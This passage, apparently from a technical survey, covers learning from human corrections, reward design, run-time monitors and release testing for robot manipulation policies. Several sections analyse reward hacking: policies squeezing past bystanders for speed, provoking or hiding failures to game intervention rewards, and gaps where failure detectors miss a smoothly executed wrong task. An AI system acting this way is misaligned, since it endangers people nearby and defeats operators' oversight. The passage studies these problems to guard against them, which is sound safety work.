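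In their method, the operator concentrates each round of supervised episodes on these weak points. The policy first makes 50 attempts without help. In the next round, the operator places the objects exactly as they were in some of the failed attempts, giving priority to attempts that went wrong earliest in the task. The remaining episodes start from the positions furthest from any already tried, in case they reveal new failures.

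During these episodes the operator corrects the policy as in HG-DAgger. If the policy drops the nut halfway, her correction can show how to pick it up again, but not how to avoid dropping it, so she finishes the correction, returns the objects to the same starting positions and demonstrates the whole task. These extra demonstrations helped most at the beginning. When a real robot had to put a marker pen in a holder, the success rate after one round was 38% with them and 14% without them, but after two rounds the results were almost identical.

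The last part of the method uses failed episodes, which imitation discards. The policy trains only on the operator's actions in successful episodes. A separate network, the value function, trains on all episodes and learns to estimate how likely an action chunk is to lead to success, with earlier success counting for more. In the final round, the policy proposes 32 action chunks at a time, and the robot executes the one with the highest estimate. By contrast, adding the policy's own successes to its training data lowered the success rate by 3.4 points in simulation.

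Ankile and colleagues compared the method with HG-DAgger on three real tasks over five rounds of corrections. The table shows how often the final policies succeeded without help in 50 trials each.

| Task | HG-DAgger | With chosen starts and extra demonstrations | With value function as well | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a pen in a holder | 42% | 64% | 76% | 34 points |
| Putting a nut on a peg | 62% | 70% | 72% | 10 points |
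| Fitting a cable into two clips | 18% | 28% | 34% | 16 points |

Only the 34-point gain is statistically significant by itself. Pooling all the rounds gives a significant gain of 6 to 12 points on each task, so the evidence for the data collection method is stronger than the last column suggests. The value function's separate contribution to the final results is not significant on any of the three tasks.

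The comparison was otherwise careful. The operator didn't know which method she was working with, and the policies took turns on the same starting positions. Each method had the same number of episodes, but the full demonstrations gave the new method's data 8–28% more time steps under human control, so part of the gain may come from extra human labour.

Choosing starting positions could also improve a robot's conduct, though Ankile and colleagues did not test this. For example, a developer could count near misses with a bystander as failures and recreate those scenes with a mannequin in place of the bystander.

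### What assisted success hides

During data collection, the operators and robots together completed 98% of 1,009 episodes across the three tasks. In the last round of the cable task, they completed all 88 episodes that began under the policy's control, while the policy alone succeeded in about a third of trials at that stage.

If $p$ is the policy's autonomous success rate and $q$ is the share of failing episodes that the operator rescues, and she never spoils a success, assisted success is

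$$A = p + (1-p)\,q .$$

With $q = 0.95$, the assisted success rate mostly measures the operator's performance. It is 95.1% for a policy that succeeds 2% of the time alone and 98.8% for one that succeeds 76% of the time alone.

Ankile and colleagues found the extreme case when they tried HIL-SERL, an existing reinforcement learning method in which an operator can take over during training. They tested it on a version of the simulated nut task in which the positions of the nut and the peg varied widely. Over nearly eight hours, the operator controlled 44.9% of the time steps. The success rate with assistance rose to 0.95, but the policy's autonomous success rate ended at 0.02. One of the 436 training episodes without a takeover succeeded.

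The operator's help had a small effect. The same training averaged 0.020 with an operator and 0.001 without one over the same period. Learning from interventions can succeed on this task, since Ankile and colleagues' own method reached 0.86. But anyone who judged the HIL-SERL policy by its assisted results would have thought it almost ready to run alone.

In a narrower version of the task, with the peg fixed and the nut always in a small area, the outcome depended on when the operator started to help. When she helped from the first step, none of three ways of intervening raised autonomous success above 0.08 in 12 hours of work. Training without her had reached 0.26 by a similar point. In another run, she started helping only after the policy had reached 0.36 alone. That policy ended at 0.94, compared with 0.90 without help, and reached 0.8 somewhat sooner. The final difference could be chance,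 and each result comes from a single training run. A software fault affected the gripper in some of the early sessions, but one session without the fault also ended at zero.

The remedy is to test the policy alone at regular intervals. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds such tests into training. Its system reduced human intervention on five real tasks to 0.77%, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, partly by letting two automated controllers help the policy, so a low rate of human intervention would not show that the policy was competent. The system periodically withholds the automated help and measures how far the robot gets along a demonstrated path. Only progress along that path counts, so the robot can't pass by moving aimlessly, and it doesn't have to move where the demonstration contains no movement.

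### How a reward lets a policy exceed its operators

Corrections still teach the policy to do what a person did. To become faster or more reliable than its operators, it needs some measure of which actions worked better. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that adds such a measure to a VLA from Physical Intelligence.

The robot first attempts the task, sometimes with an operator stepping in, and the developers label each attempt as a success or a failure. A value function then learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. In simplified form, if $R_t$ is the predicted number of remaining steps, the advantage of the next $N$ steps is

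$$A_t = R_t - R_{t+N} - N .$$

If the prediction falls from 200 steps to 120 while the robot takes 50, the advantage is $200 - 120 - 50 = 30$, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. The policy trains on all the data, including failed attempts, with an extra input that indicates whether each action had a high advantage. When the robot is in use, the developers set this input to "high", much as they always set π0.7's quality score to 5.

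This can remove habits that cloning preserves. For example, waiting one second for delayed headset video brings the cup no closer, so the wait has an advantage of −50. The robot's own attempts may also include better movements than any the operators made. Amin and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

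Later systems learn from groups of robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with data from 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%. The reward was 1 if an episode succeeded and 0 otherwise, and interventions were optional. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training with up to 96 robots and no further labels from experts.

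### When success or speed becomes the target

Under these rewards, the policy no longer simply copies the operators' conduct. Considerate behaviour persists only if it helps the robot succeed or hinders it little. With a reward of 1 for success, a robot that bumps a bystander's elbow and still puts the tea on the shelf receives the same reward as one that keeps its distance.

A reward for speed can even count against considerate behaviour. Suppose someone stands in the robot's way, and in most recorded attempts the robot waited one second, or 50 steps, for the person to move. The value function therefore learns to predict 250 remaining steps instead of 200. Waiting then has an advantage of $250 - 200 - 50 = 0$. If the robot squeezes past instead and has 150 steps left after the same second, the advantage is $250 - 150 - 50 = 50$. Training would mark squeezing past as the better action if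 some attempts included it. This is more likely with a group of robots, which makes many attempts, and their shared policy would spread the shortcut to all of them.

Speed can enter the target even when the reward mentions only success. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. For the pen and cable tasks, Ankile and colleagues used a factor of 0.997 at 15 steps a second. A five-second wait then reduces the value of a later success by a fifth:

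$$0.997^{75} \approx 0.80 .$$

At that discount, a robot in a kitchen would do better by skipping such a wait, unless skipping it lowered the robot's chance of success by more than 20%. This incentive was harmless in Ankile and colleagues' tasks because they had no bystanders.

A policy is reward hacking when it earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend. The usual performance figures would not reveal the shortcuts described here, because squeezing past people raises the number of tasks completed per hour and may leave the success rate unchanged. Developers can make the reward stricter, for example by counting any contact with a person as a failure, as Song and colleagues did when they scored their tests with people present. This still does not reward keeping a comfortable distance. The people who assign the labels can also judge only what they can see, so a policy may learn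 to produce results that look right from the camera's position.

Rewards tied to takeovers create a further problem, because they give the policy a reason to cause or avoid corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues add a bonus $b$ to the reward for actions taken by the operator, to encourage the policy to try similar ones. With a single value function, the bonus would also raise the value of whatever the robot did just before the takeover, so the policy could learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. They prevent this with two value functions:

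$$Q_{\text{bonus}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. The estimate of future value comes only from $Q_{\text{task}}$, which never includes the bonus, so the bonus doesn't raise the value of the actions that led to the takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues found this separation critical for stable training.

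RLIF instead treats the start of each intervention as a negative reward. The policy can avoid this penalty by behaving well, but also by making mistakes where the operator is unlikely to notice them or too quickly for her to react. If operators mostly intervene when a robot stops making progress, the penalty will also discourage waiting, even when the robot has stopped to let someone pass. Giving operators separate buttons for "dangerous" and "stuck" would at least let developers penalise the two differently.

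## Watching and stopping the robot while it runs

Corrections improve the next version of a policy, but people may have to stop the current version before it hurts someone. Run-time checks differ mainly in what they monitor.

| What the check examines | Input | Output | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion (safety filter) | Planned movement, positions of the robot and nearby people | The same movement, a changed one or a stop | Under a millisecond | Harm that doesn't depend on contact, such as a spill |
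| State of the policy (failure detector) | Camera images, the network's internal activity or its planned actions | A score and an alarm | From under a millisecond to over a second | Smooth performance of the wrong task |
| Meaning of the task (vision-language model) | Images and the instruction | A judgement in words or an estimate of progress | Usually too long to check every command | Sudden events, and harms it was not asked about |
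| Whole run (human supervisor) | Video or a direct view | A stop or a takeover | Human reaction time | Whatever happens while she looks away |

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods of judging robot behaviour and finds that judgements requiring little time and few resources are generally weaker evidence of whether the robot did what people wanted. A robot that works near people therefore needs several kinds of check.

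### Limits on contact

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) built one for policies that output action chunks. Their filter follows a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The specification allows two modes. In one, the robot must stop completely before it can touch anyone. In the other, it may touch a person if its kinetic energy stays below the thresholds for pain and injury.

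For a hand that is free to move away, the researchers set the limit at 0.265 joules. For a hand trapped against something it is 0.014 joules, and for an eye 0.001. If the moving part of the arm acts like a mass of 2 kilograms, the highest permitted speed is

$$v = \sqrt{2E/m},$$

which gives 51, 12 and 3 centimetres a second.

The filter uses the person's measured position to compute everywhere they could reach in the next moment, allowing for sensor delay, measurement error and the top speed of a human body. It does the same for the robot. A plan fails the check if the two regions overlap when the robot would have too much energy.

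Before each short movement, the filter plans that movement followed by a full stop, and checks both. If the plan passes, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise it carries out the stop that the filter approved one step earlier, so a robot that starts with an approved stop always has one available. Each check takes 0.20 milliseconds on average, so the filter can respond to a reaching hand long before a policy like π0.7, whose commands may depend on images three quarters of a second old.

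The guarantee depends on the measurements. If the tracking system misses a child under the table, the filter has no position for the child. Such calculations are also conservative, as Wan and colleagues note, and can reject safe movements. The limits apply to energy, so a permitted, gentle bump can still spill hot tea on someone.

### Braking without leaving the path

Many safety filters make the arm swerve rather than stop. A common type uses a control barrier function, a mathematical description of the safe region, and changes the policy's command just enough to keep the robot inside it. Near a person, this often pushes the arm sideways. The operators recorded their demonstrations without such a filter, so the next camera image may show the arm somewhere they never took it. The swerve prevents a collision, but this distribution shift makes the policy's next commands less reliable.

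Römer and colleagues avoid this by changing only the arm's speed. The filter can slow or stop the arm but never moves it off its planned path. When the person moves away, the arm is at a point it would have passed through anyway, though later than planned. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, because a speed of zero in the middle of a task could itself be unfamiliar. A policy that also receives past images could still detect the pause, and if it has learned to copy its previous action, it might then fail to start again.

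In a test on a real arm, the robot put red blocks in a box while a person picked green ones off the same table. It succeeded in 24 of 30 runs with a filter that braked it along its path, and in 13 of 30 with a barrier function that made it swerve. Across all the real tasks, the average success rate was 80% with the braking filter and 79% with no filter. Every run without the filter broke a safety limit at some point and no run with it did, although the measured runs of one task, feeding a person with a fork, used a printed face instead of a real one.

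To brake along a path, the software first has to convert each action chunk into a smooth trajectory for the joints. On three simulated tasks, this conversion alone reduced success from 91% to 70%, probably through small inaccuracies, a drop that is not visible in these averages. Braking then made little difference, but with the barrier function success was only 4%.

Braking also works only if the obstacle eventually moves. If someone leaves a box on the path, the arm will wait indefinitely. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work. A stopped arm can be in a person's way, which is why the HABIT operators had to learn to pull back.

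### How a failure detector works

A motion filter cannot tell that the cup has slipped out of the gripper. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for VLAs that looks for such failures in the network's internal activity. Each time the VLA predicts an action chunk, the software copies a list of numbers, $e_t$, from its last layer. A small second network $g$ reduces the list to one number, which the function $\sigma$ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The failure score is the running total:

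$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

The small network trains on successful and failed runs of many tasks. Annotators label only the outcome of each run, not the moment it went wrong. Training pushes the total score towards its maximum in failed runs and towards zero in successful ones. Suppose each prediction adds 0.1 to the score while the run goes well and 0.8 after the cup slips. After 40 predictions, a good run has a score of 4, and a run in which the cup slipped halfway has a score of 18. The calculation adds less than a millisecond.

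The detector also needs a threshold, which has to rise over time because the score grows even in good runs. Conformal prediction sets it from runs that are known to have succeeded. In simplified form, the developers calculate the average score $\mu_t$ at each moment from one group of successful runs. They then take 99 other successful runs and record the largest amount by which each ever exceeded that average:

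$$m_i = \max_t \,(s_t^{(i)} - \mu_t).$$

The margin $h$ is the 90th smallest of these 99 values. The alarm goes off when $s_t > \mu_t + h$. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its largest excess is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it exceeds $h$ at most 10% of the time. The full method also lets the margin vary during the run.

This limits false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. It gives no guarantee about missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed runs.

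### False alarms and missed failures

Suppose a policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, and the detector gives an alarm in 10% of the successful runs and 70% of the failed ones. The operator gets 90 false alarms and 70 correct ones, and the detector misses 30 failures. If the developers lower the threshold so that the alarm rates become 20% and 85%, missed failures fall to 15 but false alarms rise to 180. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed failure could do, which is greater if the robot is carrying knives than if it is carrying napkins.

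As the policy improves, each alarm becomes less likely to signal a real failure. If 990 of the 1,000 runs succeed and the detector keeps its original rates, the operator gets 99 false alarms and 7 correct ones. With about fourteen false alarms for every correct one, she may well stop checking them carefully.

Measured results are roughly in the range of this example. *SAFE* reports that, in simulations of tasks absent from its detector's training, the detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one 78% of the time on average, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that learns only from successful runs. Averaging the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag gives about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Both figures use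 whichever scoring method did best in each setting, which a developer could not know in advance.

The most successful of these scoring methods measures how unfamiliar a scene is. A network learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into values that resemble random noise. An unusual observation produces larger values, and their squared size is the score. This method needs no examples of failure, but a threshold set from ordinary runs can become unreliable when the scene changes. When Xu and colleagues gave a real robot a green towel instead of the usual white or grey one, or put an unfamiliar spatula beside a crumpled towel, such thresholds flagged most runs as failures, including nearly all the successful ones in some cases.

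The guarantee did not apply there because the new runs came from different conditions than the calibration runs. Some of the alarms may also have been reasonable, since many of the successful runs were slow and jerky. Recalibrating in the new setting helps, but it requires several successful runs there first. *SAFECAST* (2026) instead trains and calibrates a detector with deliberately altered scenes.

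A third approach checks whether the policy's successive plans conflict. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) presents a monitor called Sentinel, part of which compares successive action chunks where they overlap in time. If one chunk moves the arm left and the next moves it right during the same half second, the policy is behaving erratically. A reliable comparison needs many sampled chunks. With 256 samples per step, Xu and colleagues measured a delay of 1.45 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for their own score on the same task. The alarm usually came after an average successful run would have finished.

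Yu and colleagues' ARMADA system compares the whole run so far with every demonstration and uses the distance to the closest one. Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% over four real tasks. A more detailed comparison in the same paper gives 94.5% for pouring marbles and 80.2% for hanging up a mug. With perfect scores on the other two tasks, the average would still be only 93.7%, so the higher figure presumably comes from different runs.

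In one example, a detector raised a false alarm when the robot took unusually long to grasp a mug but succeeded, because the run had fallen behind the demonstrations. A robot that considerately waits for a bystander could set off the same alarm, unless the demonstrations include such waits.

Developers can combine detectors, as *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does by raising an alarm when either of two scores is too high. This catches more kinds of failure, but two detectors that each give false alarms in 10% of successful runs may together give them in up to 20%. An alarm also doesn't identify the type of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports a classifier that did so with 54–57% accuracy on real-robot tasks it had trained on, but with 13–22% accuracy on new tasks, where guessing would have scored 20%.

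### Why a familiar mistake raises no alarm

The LIBERO-CF tests showed that a policy can smoothly carry out a familiar task that nobody asked for. The scoring method that performed best in Xu and colleagues' experiments uses only the images and the robot's joint positions, so if the robot put away the tea, the run would get the same score whether the user had asked for tea or sugar.

The threshold makes the problem worse because it is based on successful runs that looked like this one. If the developers allow false alarms in 10% of successful runs, and the wrong run is indistinguishable from a successful tea run, the chance of an alarm is also at most 10%. Comparing action chunks does not help either, since a policy that ignores the instruction can still produce consistent chunks.

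The detector in *SAFE* has a better chance of noticing when a robot smoothly performs the wrong task, because the VLA's internal activity can depend on the instruction and the annotators would label the wrong task as a failure. But the training data would need to include such failures, and if a policy ignores the instruction, its internal activity may contain little trace of the conflict. The failures shown in the paper are missed grasps and insertions, unstable movements, a frozen arm and a dropped object, so it is still unknown whether the detector would catch this kind of failure.

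### Asking a separate vision-language model

A separate model can compare what the robot is doing with what the user asked. It receives recent images and the instruction, and answers a question such as "Is the robot making progress on this task?" The other part of Sentinel uses a vision-language model in this way. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the comparison of action chunks to check for erratic movement and the vision-language model to check for a lack of progress. In the sugar example, the model should be able to detect that the sugar has not moved.

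The main drawback is delay. Xu and colleagues left this model out when they tested Sentinel, to keep the comparison as close to real time as possible. If an answer takes two seconds, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second will have travelled half a metre. Such a model is therefore better suited to questions whose answers the robot can wait for, such as whether it has the right bottle before it starts to pour.

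Another option is to use the model once, before the movement begins. Wan and colleagues describe Code-as-Monitor, in which a model writes a short program that checks a condition, such as whether a cup is upright. This program runs fast enough for the control loop. The system tests whether the code works but not whether the condition is the right one for the task.

A separate model may detect dangers that a policy ignores. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, general-purpose models refused far more unsafe tasks when they answered in text than when they controlled the robot. But the separate model would have to check for harm as well as progress. If the instruction is to give hot coffee to a child, a model that checks only for progress will approve every step. Its answers would also need testing on cases where the images alone do not show whether an action is harmful.

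### When stopping is dangerous

An alarm is useful only if the robot has a safe way to respond. An empty arm bolted to a table can usually brake and stay where it is. If the arm is holding a bottle, opening the gripper drops the bottle. If it has trapped someone's hand, holding still keeps the hand trapped. A two-legged humanoid has to correct its balance continually, so cutting power to its motors makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. It needs a controlled response, such as setting down its load and lowering itself to the floor.

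*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, from November 2026, tests what happens when a policy has to abandon a prohibited task halfway. The researchers let an ordinary policy begin the task in simulation, then switched to one trained not to finish it. Their own method takes demonstrations of the prohibited task and replaces the recorded commands with ones that hold the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. They train the policy on these and on ordinary demonstrations of permitted tasks.

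| Policy in control after the switch | Finished the prohibited task | Dropped an object or caused a similar incident |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained away from the demonstrated movements | 11.7% | 27.5% |
| Trained to return to its resting position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Trained to hold still | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Counting unfinished tasks is not enough, as the second row shows. That policy was trained to make its commands differ from the prohibited demonstrations but was not shown what to do instead. It rarely finished the task but caused more than twice as many incidents as the original policy. The policy that learned to hold still moved the object only about 3 centimetres on average in two of the test groups, where it still succeeded in 93–97% of permitted tasks. When the researchers left out the ordinary demonstrations, it failed every permitted task.

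The experiments cover one VLA in simulation, with a single training run for each policy, and include only tasks in which a simple scripted hold was safe. On those tasks, an ordinary controller could have held the object just as well after receiving a stop signal. The advantage of training is that the policy recognises the prohibited task itself, but the method does not yet teach it to put down a bottle or release a hand.

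### Handing control over and taking it back

Sometimes the best response is to let a person take over. But if the robot's arms are reaching forward while the operator's leader arms hang down, the robot will lurch when it starts to copy them. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) avoids this by sending the policy's commands to both pairs of arms, so the leader arms are already in position when the operator grasps them.

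Their system also decides when to switch control between the policy and the operator. It stores the images from every moment of the policy's training runs, together with the 40 commands that followed. While the robot runs, the system finds the stored moments whose images best match the current ones and compares the policy's planned commands with the stored commands. It checks five times a second and gives the operator control if the images or commands match too poorly in two checks in a row. While she steers, the policy keeps making predictions in the background, and the system returns control once they match well enough.

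The policy must meet a stricter standard to regain control than to keep it. Tang and Zhi calibrate both thresholds on successful demonstrations that they kept out of training. On each measure, the policy loses control if its match falls in the bottom 5% of those demonstrations, and regains it only if the match rises above the bottom 30%. With a single threshold, control can switch back and forth when a score is close to the limit.

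The researchers tested the system while a robot opened the lid of a box. They moved the box by 5 centimetres in ten runs and left it in place in ten others. For comparison, they adapted two earlier methods, LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger. LazyDAgger measures how far the policy's actions differ from the operator's, and RND-DAgger measures how unfamiliar the situation is.

| Monitor | Called the operator when needed | Calls that were valid | Returned control correctly | Ordinary runs with a needless call |
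|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Zhi's system | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The same, ignoring the images | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| The same, ignoring the commands | 90% | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, better of two settings | 80% | 16% | 75% | 90% |

The system never detected that the box had moved when it ran without the images, because the planned commands still looked normal. When it ran without the commands, it sometimes returned control to the policy as soon as the scene looked right, before the policy was ready to continue.

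The perfect scores come from one task and one kind of disturbance. Ten correct calls in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%. Tang and Zhi also counted a call as valid if it came up to three seconds after the failed grasp, which is soon enough to recover the lid but too late to prevent an injury.

Control does not have to pass completely to one side. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combined the operator's command with the VLA's at every step:

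$$a = \alpha\, a_{\text{VLA}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{human}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a robot that is moving right at full speed stops if the operator pushes left at full speed, but it does not move left. With $\alpha = 0$, the operator has full control whenever she touches the stick. Another version lowers $\alpha$ automatically as the operator's and policy's commands diverge, giving the policy half the control when they are at right angles and 0.25% when they are opposite.

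Thirteen people tried these methods on two real-world tasks that π0.5 completed alone in 8.3% of runs. People steering without the policy succeeded in 34.5%. Together they succeeded in 64.3% with equal blending, 67.2% with the automatic version and 77.4% with full takeover. People were in active control less than half the time. With full takeover, their workload averaged 36 on a standard 100-point scale, compared with 54 when steering alone. In simulation, equal blending did no better than steering alone, probably because one task required people to push against the policy for a long time. For safety, a command to stop or pull back should override the policy completely, because averaging a forward command with a backward one may produce neither motion.

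### Whether the supervisor helps

A takeover improves safety only if the person makes a better choice than the robot would have. Jiang and colleagues, who found that novices stepped in earlier than others to help a simulated robot explore tunnels, also calculated what each intervention would have achieved. People with moderate or substantial experience helped the robot explore significantly more than it would have alone. Novices as a group made no significant difference, and some made the result worse. They often pointed the robot in an unhelpful direction, such as into a narrow tunnel where it was likely to get stuck.

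In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with help from people at any level of experience. It made steady progress until it chose the wrong branch near the end, and most people stepped in before then, when it did not need help.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, experienced participants at 6.8, and those in between at 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered this question, and only five people in the study had substantial experience. Each person could intervene only once per tunnel, so novices could not correct a bad decision. The result may not carry over directly to robot arms, but it is a reason to test supervisors on the outcomes of their interventions before relying on them.

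Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. This would spare them from deciding when to step in, but it makes them depend on the detector. If the robot smoothly puts away the tea, no alarm would sound, so they might not step in.

### One operator and several robots

Requests for help also allow one person to look after several robots. In Yu and colleagues' system, each robot that detects a failure joins a queue, and the next free operator takes the oldest request. Operators recorded more than twice as much correction data in the same time with three robots folding towels as with one. After two rounds of retraining, the share of human control fell by 23 percentage points, compared with 9 for an earlier method that needs constant supervision. When a failure disturbed the scene, someone still had to go to the robot and put the objects back.

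The number of robots that one operator can handle depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose twelve robots each attempt 20 tasks an hour and succeed in 95% of them. With the detector from the earlier example, which gives an alarm in 10% of successful runs and 70% of failed ones, the operator receives

$$228 \times 0.10 + 12 \times 0.70 \approx 31$$

alarms an hour. If each takes her a minute, she is busy about half the time, and a robot waits about half a minute for her on average if the alarms come at random. With 24 robots, the alarms would take 62 minutes of every hour, so the queue would keep growing. Raising the success rate to 99% would help less than one might expect. With twelve robots, her work would fall only from 31 minutes an hour to 25, because most of the alarms were false to begin with.

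The order of the queue also matters, because a robot holding a hot pan next to a person could wait behind two robots that have only crumpled a towel. Sorting requests by danger would require the detector to recognise the type of failure, and current classifiers do this no better than chance on unfamiliar real-robot tasks. Until classifiers improve, each robot needs a response that stays safe for as long as the operator might take to reach it.

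## Testing before release and responsibility afterwards

Supervisors and alarms miss some failures, so a developer also has to decide before release whether the remaining failures are rare and mild enough for where the robot will work. An ordinary success rate is poor evidence for that decision because it counts a dropped napkin and a burned hand as one failure each.

### Questions for a release decision

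| What the developer needs to know | Test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Can the policy do the task alone? | Trials in which nobody can steer the robot | Successes, and every use of the emergency stop |
| Does it do what the user asks? | A familiar scene with an unfamiliar request, as in LIBERO-CF | Which task the robot did |
| Does it hold back from harm? | Safe and unsafe versions of the same movement, as in HazardArena | How far the unsafe version got |
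| How does it treat people? | People entering the workspace at unplanned moments, as in HABIT | Contacts, closest distance, time taken to yield |
| Does it cope with another robot or room? | Shifted joint sensors, a heavier arm, new furniture and lighting | Changes in all the results above |
| Can people stop it? | Stop commands at every stage of the task | Delay, and what happened to the load |

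Someone still needs an emergency stop during the first test. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the humanoid maker Figure aborts a trial and counts it as a failure if a person has to step in for safety. On that basis, pretraining on human video raised Figure's success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%. The rule keeps trials that needed a safety intervention from counting as successes, but the success rate doesn't show whether the 44% of failures were mostly missed grasps or mostly near-collisions, so developers should also publish the number of safety stops. Stopping a trial also prevents testers from seeing what the arm would have done next. They can let a dangerous run continue to the end if they replace the bystander with a mannequin, though the policy may not treat a mannequin like a person.

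Peng and colleagues score safety separately from success. They write each safety rule in a formal logic, for example that one step must not happen before another. Software turns the rule into a small state machine that reads the simulator at every timestep. If the robot breaks the rule, the machine stays in its "violated" state but the run continues, so every run is scored on both the task and safety. Between 6% and 21% of the successful runs broke a rule. Two policies with nearly the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often this happened.

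The 1,000 test scenarios change only one thing at a time, such as the target's appearance, its position, the background or the wording of the instruction, while the safety rules stay the same. This makes it easier to identify which change caused a failure. The method is harder to apply to a real robot, because a kitchen camera can't track every drop of liquid as a simulator can.

### What a clean record proves

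Suppose a robot completes 300 independent trials without a harmful event. If each trial has a probability $p$ of harm, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that would make this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099 .$$

A policy that completes 300 trials without harm could still cause harm in about 1% of runs. At that rate, a household robot that does 20 tasks a day would harm someone or something every five days on average. In general, $n$ clean trials give an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the rate of harm, at 95% confidence. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean trials, or 2,500 hours of testing at five minutes each. A single harmful event in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

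The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Suppose the developer runs 30 trials in each of ten kitchens. If the danger comes from the kitchen itself, such as a low lamp that dazzles the camera, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 300. Seeing no failures in ten kitchens is compatible with up to 26% of kitchens being dangerous. Ankile and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulation, where failures were concentrated in certain starting positions.

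Testing several versions of a policy weakens the evidence that a pass provides. A policy that causes harm in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test trials without causing harm. If a developer tests up to ten such versions and releases the first that passes, the chance that one of them passes is about 40%. Developers should therefore report how many versions they tested. Retraining also changes the policy, so strictly speaking the 300 trials start again with every update.

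Near misses give information sooner than injuries do. If the arm comes within 10 centimetres of someone's face in 3% of runs, 300 trials will include about nine such cases. Nobody knows how many such near misses occur for each injury, but a rise from nine to thirty after an update would be a good reason to delay its release.

### Records that would help an investigator

If a released robot carries tea too close to someone's head and spills it, an investigator first needs to know whether the policy or a remote operator was in control. The investigator then replays the stored camera images and joint readings through the same version of the policy. If the policy often plans the same path, the cause probably lies in the policy. If it never does, the investigator should look at the motors, the network connection or a change made by other software.

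If the policy is at fault, the investigator turns to the training data. The images and commands would show that some operators passed close to people, but not why. The investigator can find out why only if the developer kept other records with each demonstration.

| Record | What it could explain |
|---|---|
| Operator, under a pseudonym | Whether the close passes were one person's habit |
| Interface, including delay and filters | Whether the operator was overshooting because of late video |
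| Everything the operator could see | Whether she avoided the person by direct sight, outside the robot's view |
| Joint calibration | Whether the recorded angles matched the real arm |
| Instructions to operators and reviewers | Whether anyone had asked for a minimum distance |
| Pay scheme and quotas | Whether hurrying past people earned more |
| Interventions, with reasons | Whether operators had already corrected this movement |

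Suppose 80 demonstrations contain a close pass and 70 of them come from one site. If operators there stood beside the robot and saw the bystander directly, the cameras may have missed the person, and the remedy is to change the camera view. If they all used the robot's cameras but had to meet a quota of completed episodes, the quota may be the cause. Investigators could not tell these two explanations apart without the last six records in the table.

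Buyers of data may not receive all this. The data supplier Labelbox lists synchronised video, action and state streams, annotations and success labels among its deliverables, but not operators' instructions, pay or view of the scene. Outside partners record some of Labelbox's data, so a developer may have to ask one of them how an operator worked. Requesting these records in the purchase contract is much easier than reconstructing them after an accident.

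Detailed logs carry their own risks, since a log kept to explain a spill could end up in a divorce case. *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) discusses home devices as a constant source of legal evidence and begins with a husband in Taiwan who suspected his wife of an affair. Keeping a short buffer and saving it only after a contact, a stop or a complaint would reduce this risk, but the robot would lose the record of near misses that nobody noticed.

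### How far attribution methods can trace a motion

Attribution methods estimate which training examples produced a particular behaviour. Influence functions, which CUPID uses to rank demonstrations, could in principle work for a single harmful motion. Let $o^*$ be what the robot observed before the spill and $a^*$ the action it took. The effect of removing demonstration $z$ from a set of $N$ is approximately

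$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid o^*) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid o^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z),$$

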